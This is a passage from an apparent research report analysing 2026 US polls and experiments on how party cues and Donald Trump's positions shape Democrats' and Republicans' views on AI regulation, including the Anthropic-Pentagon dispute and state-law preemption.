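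The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive to people who learned that the leader disagreed as to people who did not learn the leader's position. Participants seemed to treat the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of information and add their effects together. To use invented figures again, if an argument raised support by 5 points and a leader's opposition lowered it by 8, someone who encountered both would end up about 3 points less supportive. If loyalty had made people dismiss the argument, they would have ended up 8 points less supportive.

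Arguments can therefore still persuade people when cues are strong. But Tappin and colleagues tested cues from the leaders of people's own parties, so the result is mainly about loyalty. It does not show that a Democrat would be as receptive to an argument from Trump himself.

Other evidence suggests that party cues are weaker in everyday life. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarizes an experiment that Rasmus Skytte published in 2025. Skytte made two versions of each of 70 news articles about political proposals, one with the original party cues and one without. Representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans took part. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than those in many earlier experiments with simplified material. Real articles often describe a policy in some detail and mention the parties' positions only in passing or ambiguously.

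Skytte's experiment is the most realistic of these and has the largest sample, but it measures only the effect of adding party cues to a single article. Months of coverage could have a larger effect, especially if the same politician appears in much of it.

### What would make cues strong or weak on AI

How much people know about a policy explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. People who can judge a bill for themselves have less need to rely on who supports it, as Ma and Miles found with a tax cut. The evidence is not entirely consistent. Barber and Pope found that people with little political knowledge were more likely to follow Trump, while *Affect or Ideology* found little sign that political interest or knowledge of the parties' positions changed reactions to cues. But general political knowledge is different from understanding a particular bill, and someone who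 follows every election may still not know what a trade agreement would do.

Most AI legislation is probably more like the trade agreement than the tax cut. Few people can work out how preemption would affect them, or what would follow from requiring a licence above a certain amount of computing power. On questions like these, party cues should have large effects when people first hear them. They should matter less for simple questions, such as whether a company should test a dangerous product before selling it, which people can answer from their sense of right and wrong.

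AI also resembles trade in that its gains and losses are uncertain and many people worry about losing out. If Ma and Miles are right about why warnings worked, a Democrat who hears that Trump wants to override state AI laws should become more suspicious of overriding them. Hearing that Democratic leaders support those laws should affect her less. A warning from her own party could lower her support for overriding the laws at least as much as Trump's endorsement, so a drop in her support would not by itself show that she dislikes him.

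How much argument people hear should matter too. If Tappin and colleagues are right, a Republican who hears a good case for mandatory testing should give it about as much weight after learning that Trump opposes testing. Trump's opposition could still lower that person's support by more than the case raised it. By September 2026, company leaders, senators and the president were arguing in public about AI's dangers, so many people had arguments to consider as well as politicians' endorsements.

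Surveys about AI may also exaggerate the effect of a name. Trump is hard to ignore in a question that describes a bill in one sentence and adds "President Trump supports this bill." A long article might mention him only once, after explaining what the bill would do. Skytte's evidence suggests that his name should change opinion much less in the article. But Trump's statements are sometimes as simple as a survey question. Someone who sees only his post about the one guardrail AI needs will learn where he stands but almost nothing about testing or audits.

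The experiments also lead to testable predictions about what would happen if Trump endorsed mandatory testing. Barber and Pope's results imply that many Republicans would follow him, even though it would mean more regulation. Nicholson's results imply that some Democrats would turn against testing, and *Affect or Ideology* suggests that this effect would be strongest among those with the most polarized feelings about the parties. If the Politico results are any guide, though, his endorsement would attract Trump voters about twice as strongly as it repelled Harris voters, so total support for testing could rise.

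## Party differences on AI regulation when no politician is named

Many polls in 2026 asked about safety tests, off switches or the speed of AI development without naming a politician. Their results provide a baseline for measuring how Trump's name affects support for AI rules. Democrats and Republicans mostly gave similar answers about specific safety measures. They differed more on whether the government had done enough or whether AI was moving too fast.

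### How far apart the parties are

In early 2026, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults for the report between 17 February and 20 March. Among Democrats, 77 percent said "too little", compared with 53 percent of Republicans, a gap of 24 points. When the center asked again between 16 June and 19 July, the figures were 80 and 58 percent (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans said the government had done too much, while 31 percent of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount.

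The gap was also 22 points in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Democrats and Republicans agreed much more about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control was highly important, and the shares were similar in both parties.

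The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stricter AI rules, asked the most detailed questions about particular measures in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The table also includes a question from YouGov (2026), which polled Americans for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
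| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| The most powerful systems should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Congress should require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
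| Government review should be required, not voluntary | AI Policy Institute, June | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Government experts should test AI models | AI Policy Institute, June | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| States may regulate AI, at least until Congress acts | AI Policy Institute, June | 73% | 67% | 6 |
| More powerful AI should be banned for now (the alternative was no regulation) | AI Policy Institute, June | 73% | 56% | 17 |

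AIPI's sample included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the party gaps it found have margins of error of about 7 to 10 points. Of the AIPI gaps in the table, only the gap on a ban is clearly too large to be due to chance. The parties therefore seem to agree more on tests and off switches than on stopping development, although most Republicans still preferred a ban to no regulation.

The Annenberg question names no politician, but people answering it are judging a government that Trump has led since January 2025. Republicans who answer "about the right amount" may be defending him, and Democrats who answer "too little" may be criticising him. A question about what a bill should require gives them less opportunity to do so, which could explain why the parties disagreed more about the government's record than about mandatory tests.

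The question on government experts may show a similar reaction. AIPI told respondents that the federal government was already working with AI companies to test models, and Democrats were 9 points less supportive than Republicans. Democrats were just as supportive as Republicans of a bill in Congress that would make companies do the testing, so they may have been reluctant to trust tests run by Trump's government. The 9-point difference is close to the margin of error, however, so it is only weak evidence of this.

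The difference between YouGov's 5-point gap on the speed of AI and AP-NORC's 22-point gap is harder to explain. Between the two polls, Trump publicly rejected calls for a slowdown, which could have made Republicans less willing to say AI was moving too fast. But the pollsters also used different samples and slightly different wording. In a January poll, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say AI use was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Telling whether Trump widened the gap would require one pollster to have asked the same question before and after his remarks.

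### Compared with immigration and the economy

In its first survey of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people who thought the two would have done about the same, at 24 percent.

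AI is therefore less polarized than these older issues, but by only about 10 points on this measure. The question names two politicians, and most Democrats will say that Harris would have done better than Trump on almost anything. Among the same respondents, the parties were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey doesn't show how much the gaps on immigration or the economy would shrink if the questions named no politician, so the 24-point gap can't be compared with the 75-point one.

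### Safety and Trump in the same poll

AIPI's poll of 15 and 16 September asked the same 1,007 likely voters about AI and about Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is the higher priority in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Innovation is the higher priority in AI | 10% | 18% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% |
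| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% |

The two partisan gaps are:

- Putting safety first: 80 − 73 = 7 points
- Approving of Trump's handling of AI policy: 40 − 4 = 36 points

The gap on Trump is about five times as large as the gap on safety. It would be even larger if measured by disapproval, at 68 points (86 − 18), because so many Republicans were unsure. The gap on safety is small enough that it could be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 8 points if the September poll had about as many Democrats and Republicans as the June one.

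The contrast suggests that Democrats and Republicans can disagree sharply about Trump while wanting much the same thing from AI policy, and that polls on his performance are a poor guide to what Republicans want. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety first, even though the interviews took place within days of his remarks that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

Many Republicans who put safety first may not have realised they were disagreeing with Trump. Only 42 percent of Republicans thought he put innovation first, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent weren't sure. A Republican who believes Trump puts safety first could do the same out of loyalty. If more Republicans learned where he stood, the 7-point gap might grow.

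Dislike of Trump may still affect Democrats' views on AI, despite this contrast. Sixty-three percent of Democrats thought he put innovation first, and some may have chosen safety for that reason. The two questions also measure different things, because one is about a goal and the other is about a politician's performance. AIPI didn't ask about the same policy with and without Trump's name, and its results list two questions about him before the one on safety. If voters answered in that order, he was already on their minds when they chose a priority.

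"Safety" is also vague. One voter may be thinking of chatbots that harm children and another of AI that escapes human control, and the question doesn't ask them to give anything up for safety. The 73 percent of Republicans who put safety first are therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than the 72 percent who backed a bill requiring tests, especially since AIPI told voters that opponents thought the bill would slow innovation.

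### Disagreement over jobs

Parties that agree about safety tests may still disagree about how AI will affect the economy. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and the job market, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group respondents with similar patterns of answers.

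*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the method produced four types of belief. One group expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while another expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. People who felt threatened preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation of businesses or bans on some automated systems. The optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

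This research is a good reason not to take bipartisan agreement on AI for granted, but it is about jobs and prices. Someone who expects AI to create jobs may still want companies to test it for dangerous abilities. The Annenberg surveys also found a party difference over jobs, with 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans in the summer expecting AI to have a negative effect on employment. Northeastern University reported that in another survey, of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, retraining workers had support across party lines and was far more popular than the alternatives.

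Some differences between Democrats and Republicans have little to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans frequently used AI in their jobs in the first quarter of 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education. When they also controlled for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more.

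A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40 percent of graduates and 20 percent of other workers use AI frequently, whatever their party. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans are graduates (all these figures are invented), the rates are:

- Democrats: 0.50 × 40 + 0.50 × 20 = 30 percent
- Republicans: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 percent

Bloom and Makridis studied AI use, where the parties differ by 5 points even though party itself has no effect on use. Differences in education, age or occupation could likewise explain part of the gap on AI regulation, but their study doesn't show how much.

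Education and jobs could not explain one difference between the parties. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think they might lose their jobs to AI, but by early 2026 they differed by 4.2 points. This gap is small and recent, but it supports the warning that beliefs about AI and work are becoming partisan.

### Ideology in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign that conservatives resist AI regulation, despite their general preference for less government. In December 2025, the researchers asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The American average was 5.4.

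After controlling for other characteristics, people on the left scored 0.13 points higher than people on the right, and neither group differed significantly from the centre. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. Opinions about regulation therefore depended much more on how dangerous people thought AI was than on their politics.

Each person also compared nine pairs of proposed regulations. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and left and right hardly differed. This result is more convincing than the first because people had to choose between two proposals and couldn't simply agree with a statement.

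Neither result rules out partisanship. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not by party. A Democrat with moderate economic views may still detest Trump. *Affect or Ideology* found that people's feelings about the parties predicted their reactions to a sponsor when their ideology did not. The regression also pooled all seven countries, so it could miss a relationship that exists only in the United States.

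### How reliable the polls are

Polls can exaggerate support for regulation because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster states. In AIPI's June poll, 82 to 86 percent of voters agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI, including the one about an off switch. Support was lower, at 62 to 69 percent, on four questions that made voters choose between two approaches to oversight. The questions covered different policies, so agreement bias may explain only part of the difference.

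Agreement bias can also hide disagreement between the parties. If a fifth of each party agreed with everything, a 10-point gap among everyone else would shrink to 8 points in the published result. People who click through a survey without reading have a similar effect. In the seven-country study, 43.5 percent of American respondents failed an attention check that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. But the check was demanding, and Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences when they analyzed only the people who passed.

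Answers also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. AIPI found that 63 percent of voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory guardrails. Together, these results suggest that most voters want binding rules and would accept a ban mainly if the only alternative were no regulation.

AIPI's online sample may also have problems. Only 46 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 supported the testing bill, compared with 83 percent of those aged 65 and over. That 37-point gap is far larger than the party gap on any of the poll's AI questions. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AP-NORC found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among people over 60. In the Annenberg survey, the youngest adults also wanted slightly more regulation than the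 oldest. The questions differ, but the contrast raises the possibility that many of AIPI's younger respondents were unusual or inattentive.

AIPI wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding that both parties support them. But many of its questions gave arguments from both sides, and the Annenberg and AP-NORC surveys, which draw on randomly recruited panels, also found broad concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Advocacy groups are therefore unlikely to have invented the widespread support for regulation. The evidence that the parties hardly differ on specific measures is weaker, because most of it comes from AIPI.

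Other advocates name the parties in their poll questions. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, asked whether Democratic leaders should "work hard to block" Republicans' policy on state AI laws or seek a compromise with the Trump administration. The answers can show how combative voters want their leaders to be, but they can't serve as a neutral baseline for opinion on preemption.

Many people also know little about AI. In the seven-country study, only about 23 percent answered all three factual questions correctly, one of which asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company. A third of Americans in the first Annenberg survey weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation. Support for rules does not seem to come from ignorance, since people who answered all three questions correctly were more supportive than everyone else. But people who want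 rules and know little about the choices are likely to look to politicians for guidance on the details.

Americans' opinions about AI are moderately stable. The Annenberg surveys interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centers nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order both times. Annenberg did not report a correlation for regulation. Over those months, opposition to local data centers rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Trump wants data centers built faster, so Republicans who came to oppose them moved away from his position. They were probably reacting to something other than party loyalty, such as electricity prices or plans to build near their homes.

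It is less clear how much people care. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which party would better handle each of seven issues, 16 percent had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the others. It is also easy to prefer a candidate who supports guardrails when a pollster asks only about AI. In an election, a Republican who wants mandatory safety tests may still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because she cares more about immigration or dislikes Democrats too much to vote for one.

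## What changes when Trump or his officials are named

In February 2026 the Trump administration and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began a public fight over how the military could use them. One pollster asked Americans about the underlying issues just before Trump took a side. Another asked about the fight itself two weeks later and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 28 points in the first poll and by 64 points in the second.

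### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant broader access or lose the contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Dario Amodei publicly stated the two conditions on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which Fox News described as a first for an American company. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was retaliating against it and violating its First Amendment rights.

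Fox News also reported on the company's political connections. Amodei had reportedly endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, and several of Anthropic's policy and communications staff had worked for Democrats, though others had worked for Republicans, including in Trump's first administration. By March, a Republican who had followed the story could easily have thought Anthropic was an ally of the Democrats.

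The earlier poll is Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which covered 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Trump's post. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned it. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. The table lists the questions from most general to most specific.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
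|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products | Morning Consult | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to rule out uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (only people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% | 18 |
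| The government should not use emergency laws to make AI companies comply | Morning Consult | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Anthropic is right, not Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

4 percent of Democrats sided with Hegseth, compared with 62 percent of Republicans. Hegseth is one of Trump's best-known officials, so his name should act as a strong party cue and produce a gap like this.

The gap between the parties seems to owe more to Republicans siding with their own administration, or against a company Trump had called radical, than to Democrats rejecting whatever Hegseth wanted. Independents sided with Anthropic by 60 percent to 17, which made Democrats 18 points more favourable to the company than independents, and Republicans 46 points less. Independents are only a rough baseline, because many lean towards a party. Change Research also named Hegseth and Anthropic in the same question,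 so its results can't separate loyalty to Hegseth from dislike of Anthropic.

### Why the jump to 64 points is not proof

Hegseth's name was one of several differences between the polls. Morning Consult interviewed adults, while Change Research interviewed registered voters, who tend to be more partisan. Change Research also presented the arguments that Anthropic's limits were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. A Republican who has always put the armed forces first could choose the second argument regardless of who made it.

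Events between the polls could also have changed opinion. Trump attacked Anthropic, Hegseth blacklisted it, the company went to court and the United States launched Operation Epic Fury, its military campaign against Iran. A war could make people less patient with a supplier that sets conditions. Many people were also hearing about the dispute for the first time, since 56 percent of Morning Consult's sample had heard little or nothing about it on 25 February. Some of what they learned had nothing to do with party. Several Trump voters told Change Research that a company that takes government money must let the government use what it bought. One compared Anthropic to a maker of forks that forbids customers to use them right-handed.

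The two questions about the dispute itself offer the fairest comparison. In February, 44 percent of Republicans who knew about it called the penalties necessary for national security, and 39 percent called them overreach. In March they backed Hegseth by 62 to 14. The questions still differ, because someone can think Anthropic was wrong to refuse and also think the punishment went too far.

Change Research also asked the same voters, without naming anyone, what should happen when an AI company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent would let the company decide, 17 percent would let the military use the software anyway and 23 percent wanted a compromise. When the question named Anthropic and Hegseth, support for the company rose 5 points to 47 percent and support for the military rose 14 points to 31 percent. This is close to a proper test of what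 the names change, but the question with the names didn't offer a compromise, so some of the increase must have come from people who could no longer choose one. Change Research's summary gives party figures only for the question with the names, so it's unclear whether Republicans moved more than Democrats.

The pollster could easily have tested this more strictly by asking a random half of the sample about "the Defense Department" and the other half about "Secretary Hegseth", in otherwise identical questions. Without that comparison, the size of the cue effect is a guess. But an increase from 18 points to 64 in two weeks is far too large for sampling error and probably too large for wording alone, so the administration's involvement very likely accounts for some of it.

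The dispute does not seem to have made the wider public discount Anthropic's concerns. By early October, 57 percent of registered voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49 percent in August 2025, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

### Whether Republicans follow Trump on AI rules

Republicans backed the administration against one company. It is harder to tell whether they also take their opinions on AI regulation from Trump, partly because his position has changed. In May 2026 he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced models before release, and he told Fox News that there should be some safeguards.

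Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Seventy-seven percent supported the testing plan that Trump was considering, and 89 percent agreed with his remark about safeguards. In Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, the group presented these results as agreement with the president.

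Republicans agree with Trump, but the poll can't show who was following whom. Every respondent read his name in those two questions, so there is no comparison group that answered without seeing it. A later question left him out, and 71 percent of the same Republicans said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems. Another 17 percent preferred voluntary testing, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards at all. The 6-point difference between that 71 percent and the 77 percent who supported letting the government test models doesn't measure the effect of Trump's name, because requiring tests by law is a stronger policy. The questionnaire also lists the questions about Trump first, so respondents may still have had him in mind.

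One question offered a choice between the views of two Trump appointees. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had said "we've got to let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure that things stayed safe. Republicans preferred Bessent's view by 71 percent to 12. Loyalty to Trump could not settle the choice, since both men had served him. Bessent's view may have had an advantage, though, because few people would object to a promise of safety. White House signals were so mixed in May that a Republican who wanted to follow the administration could have taken either side.

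Politico's *Poll* (2026), from the same month, gives better evidence that attachment to Trump matters, because it separates Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Politico asked both groups to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA voters split evenly, at 42 percent each, while 54 percent of other Trump voters chose safety. MAGA voters were also more likely than other Trump voters to think the administration had done enough to keep the country ahead in AI (55 percent to 43) and less likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42 percent to 51).

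Barber and Pope's research on Trump's followers would predict these differences. But the differences are modest, at 9 to 12 points, and may have existed before Trump said anything about AI. People who join a nationalist movement may be more eager than other conservatives to beat China, whatever the movement's leader thinks. Even the most committed group did not simply adopt the president's programme. Only 13 percent of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of AI regulation, and about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters did not accept the idea that no regulation was best.

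### Preemption in red and blue states

Preemption is a harder test of loyalty, because Trump has pushed for it repeatedly and many Republican state politicians oppose it. Toscano and Stone studied it with an experiment in their survey of almost 6,200 voters, which covered the whole country and added larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each person read about one candidate for the House in 2026. The researchers randomly made the candidate a Democrat or a Republican, and randomly gave the candidate one of three positions:

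- making AI companies liable for harms to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

People then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely".

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Republicans' reactions to preemption varied by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his voters reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the states where he did worst, his voters favoured such candidates. These reactions roughly cancelled out nationally, so Republicans overall were close to neutral.

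Party feeling may explain the difference better than opinions about federalism. Democrats wrote most of the state AI laws that preemption would override in California and New York, so a Republican there may welcome a federal law that blocks them. In Utah or Florida, preemption would override Republicans. Politico reported that the White House had told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to block state laws. So Republicans in red states were hearing from their own side that Trump was wrong. Toscano and Stone did not test this explanation.

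The experiment shows that many Republicans dislike one of Trump's AI policies when they aren't told it is his, but not how they would respond if they were told. The vote shifts are also respondents' own predictions of how they would react to a candidate described in one sentence, and Toscano and Stone advise treating them cautiously. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, titled its summary *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. That is a stronger claim than the results on power plants support, since the full study found at most extremely modest losses for red-state Republicans on that issue.

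### Before and after Trump rejected a slowdown

In September Trump opposed new safeguards far more openly than before. He called warnings about AI a hoax and argued that regulation would help China, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). If Republicans took their views on AI directly from him, their support for safety rules should have fallen sharply.

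Republican support for AI safety regulation did not collapse. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 71 percent of Republicans wanted mandatory testing and 77 percent put protecting the public interest first. Two to three days after Trump rejected a slowdown, 73 percent told the AI Policy Institute that safety was their priority. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 61 percent of Republican voters wanted stricter government regulation of AI, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. A third of Republicans told the same pollsters that Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, 商傳媒 reported.

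These pollsters asked different questions, so their polls could have missed a fall of 5 or even 10 points. Republicans may also have changed how worried they were without changing what they wanted done. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That gap may have existed before September.

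The AI Policy Institute's September poll, *Trump and AI*, also asked about Trump's overall performance. Seventy-seven percent of Republicans approved of it, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy. Republicans were far more likely to be unsure about his handling of AI, but no more likely to disapprove of it. Eighteen percent disapproved of his handling of AI, compared with 23 percent for his overall performance.

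Some Republicans knew they disagreed with Trump. Since 73 percent put safety first and 42 percent thought he put innovation first, at least 15 percent (73 + 42 − 100) must have held both views.

Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, but only 63 percent thought he put innovation ahead of safety. Even if all of those 63 percent disapproved, at least another 23 percent disapproved without believing that he favoured innovation. Only 3 percent of Democrats thought he put safety first, so at least 20 percent disapproved while unsure which he preferred. Some may have had other complaints, such as his treatment of Anthropic. But 95 percent of Democrats also disapproved of his performance as president, which strongly suggests that many were judging Trump himself rather than his AI policy.

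That is good evidence that dislike of Trump affects how Democrats rate his record on AI, but much weaker evidence that it affects the rules they want. The same dislike probably raises overall disapproval of his handling of AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved in AP-NORC's September survey. In November, Reuters/Ipsos found 56 percent of registered voters disapproving and 26 percent approving, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

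### When Trump calls the opposition Democratic

Trump has also tried to make AI a partisan issue. On 19 September he listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes he blames on "Radical Left Dumocrats", and wrote that it had begun with an attack on data centres. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, checked the claim against a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters published that week. In that survey, 75 percent of Democrats opposed building data centres to power AI, but so did 47 percent of Republicans.

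A message like this gives Republicans an out-party cue about an opinion that nearly half of them hold. It is unclear whether the message worked. Two weeks later, 43 percent of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they supported limits on data centre construction. That is slightly lower than the 47 percent who opposed construction, but the questions and samples differed.

Prominent figures on the right also disagreed with Trump. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, as campaigning against AI alongside Bernie Sanders. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted a one-year halt to new data centres and slower AI development. When politicians they trust disagree, voters are freer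 to decide for themselves.

Democrats can use Trump's name even against a Republican who disagrees with him on AI. Rogers had openly broken with Trump on slowing AI down, but ABC News reported that his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used the president's statements on AI against Rogers. El-Sayed told voters that Rogers would put "whatever Donald Trump wants" ahead of them. This strategy relied on negative partisanship because it asked people to ignore Rogers's stated position and vote on their opinion of Trump.

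There is some evidence that Trump's enthusiasm has reassured his supporters. In a Harris Poll from May, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology might be one reason for the gap, but pointed out that younger voters lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. People often misremember what they thought a year ago, so surveys that repeated the same question over several years are more useful.

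### Trust in the United States as a regulator

Pew Research Center has one such series, and its surveys also show that a question can bring Trump to mind without naming him. In March 2025, two months into his second term, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, trusted it at least somewhat (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

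Democrats were 18 points less likely than Republicans to trust the U.S. to regulate AI, even though they generally want more regulation of it. But 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans. The most likely reason for their lower trust in the U.S. is that people asked about "the U.S." thought of whoever was running it.

However, Republicans might trust their own country more than the European Union under any president, and one survey from 2025 can't rule that out. Answers to the same question under Biden would settle this. If the answers depend on who is president, Democrats should have trusted the United States more than Republicans did then.

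Pew's question about concern does cover both presidencies. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The figures for 2023 and 2025 are:

- Republicans: 59 percent in 2023, 50 percent in June 2025
- Democrats: 46 percent in 2023, 51 percent in June 2025

Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was president, and their concern fell by 9 points as Democrats' rose by 5. One would expect this pattern if people worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it. However, some of the Republican decline may have come before Trump returned to office.

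Dislike of Trump can't be the main reason Democrats became more concerned about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president. That was 15 points of their 20-point increase. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, probably did more to raise their concern than any politician did.

### Experiments that vary the party

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke randomly varied which party appeared in a story about AI. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), is about how Americans react when parties use AI to win votes. They ran three studies between April and June 2024, when Biden was president.

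Researchers first asked 1,199 people about 15 campaign uses of AI, from transcribing speeches to faking videos of opponents. People worried most about deception. For example, 72 percent were worried about faked videos that attack an opponent, compared with 50 percent who were worried about using AI to decide where a campaign spends its resources.

In the next study, 1,985 people read about campaigns using AI for deception, for voter outreach or for running their operations, or read nothing. A few sentences about deception raised support for a complete stop to AI development and use to 38 percent, from 29 percent among those who read nothing, even though such a ban would go far beyond elections.

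The last study comes closest to testing negative partisanship. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. They randomly assigned people within each group to read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, to read the same about Republican candidates, or to read nothing. If people judge AI by which party benefits from it, Democrats should have become more hostile to AI mainly after reading about Republican deception.

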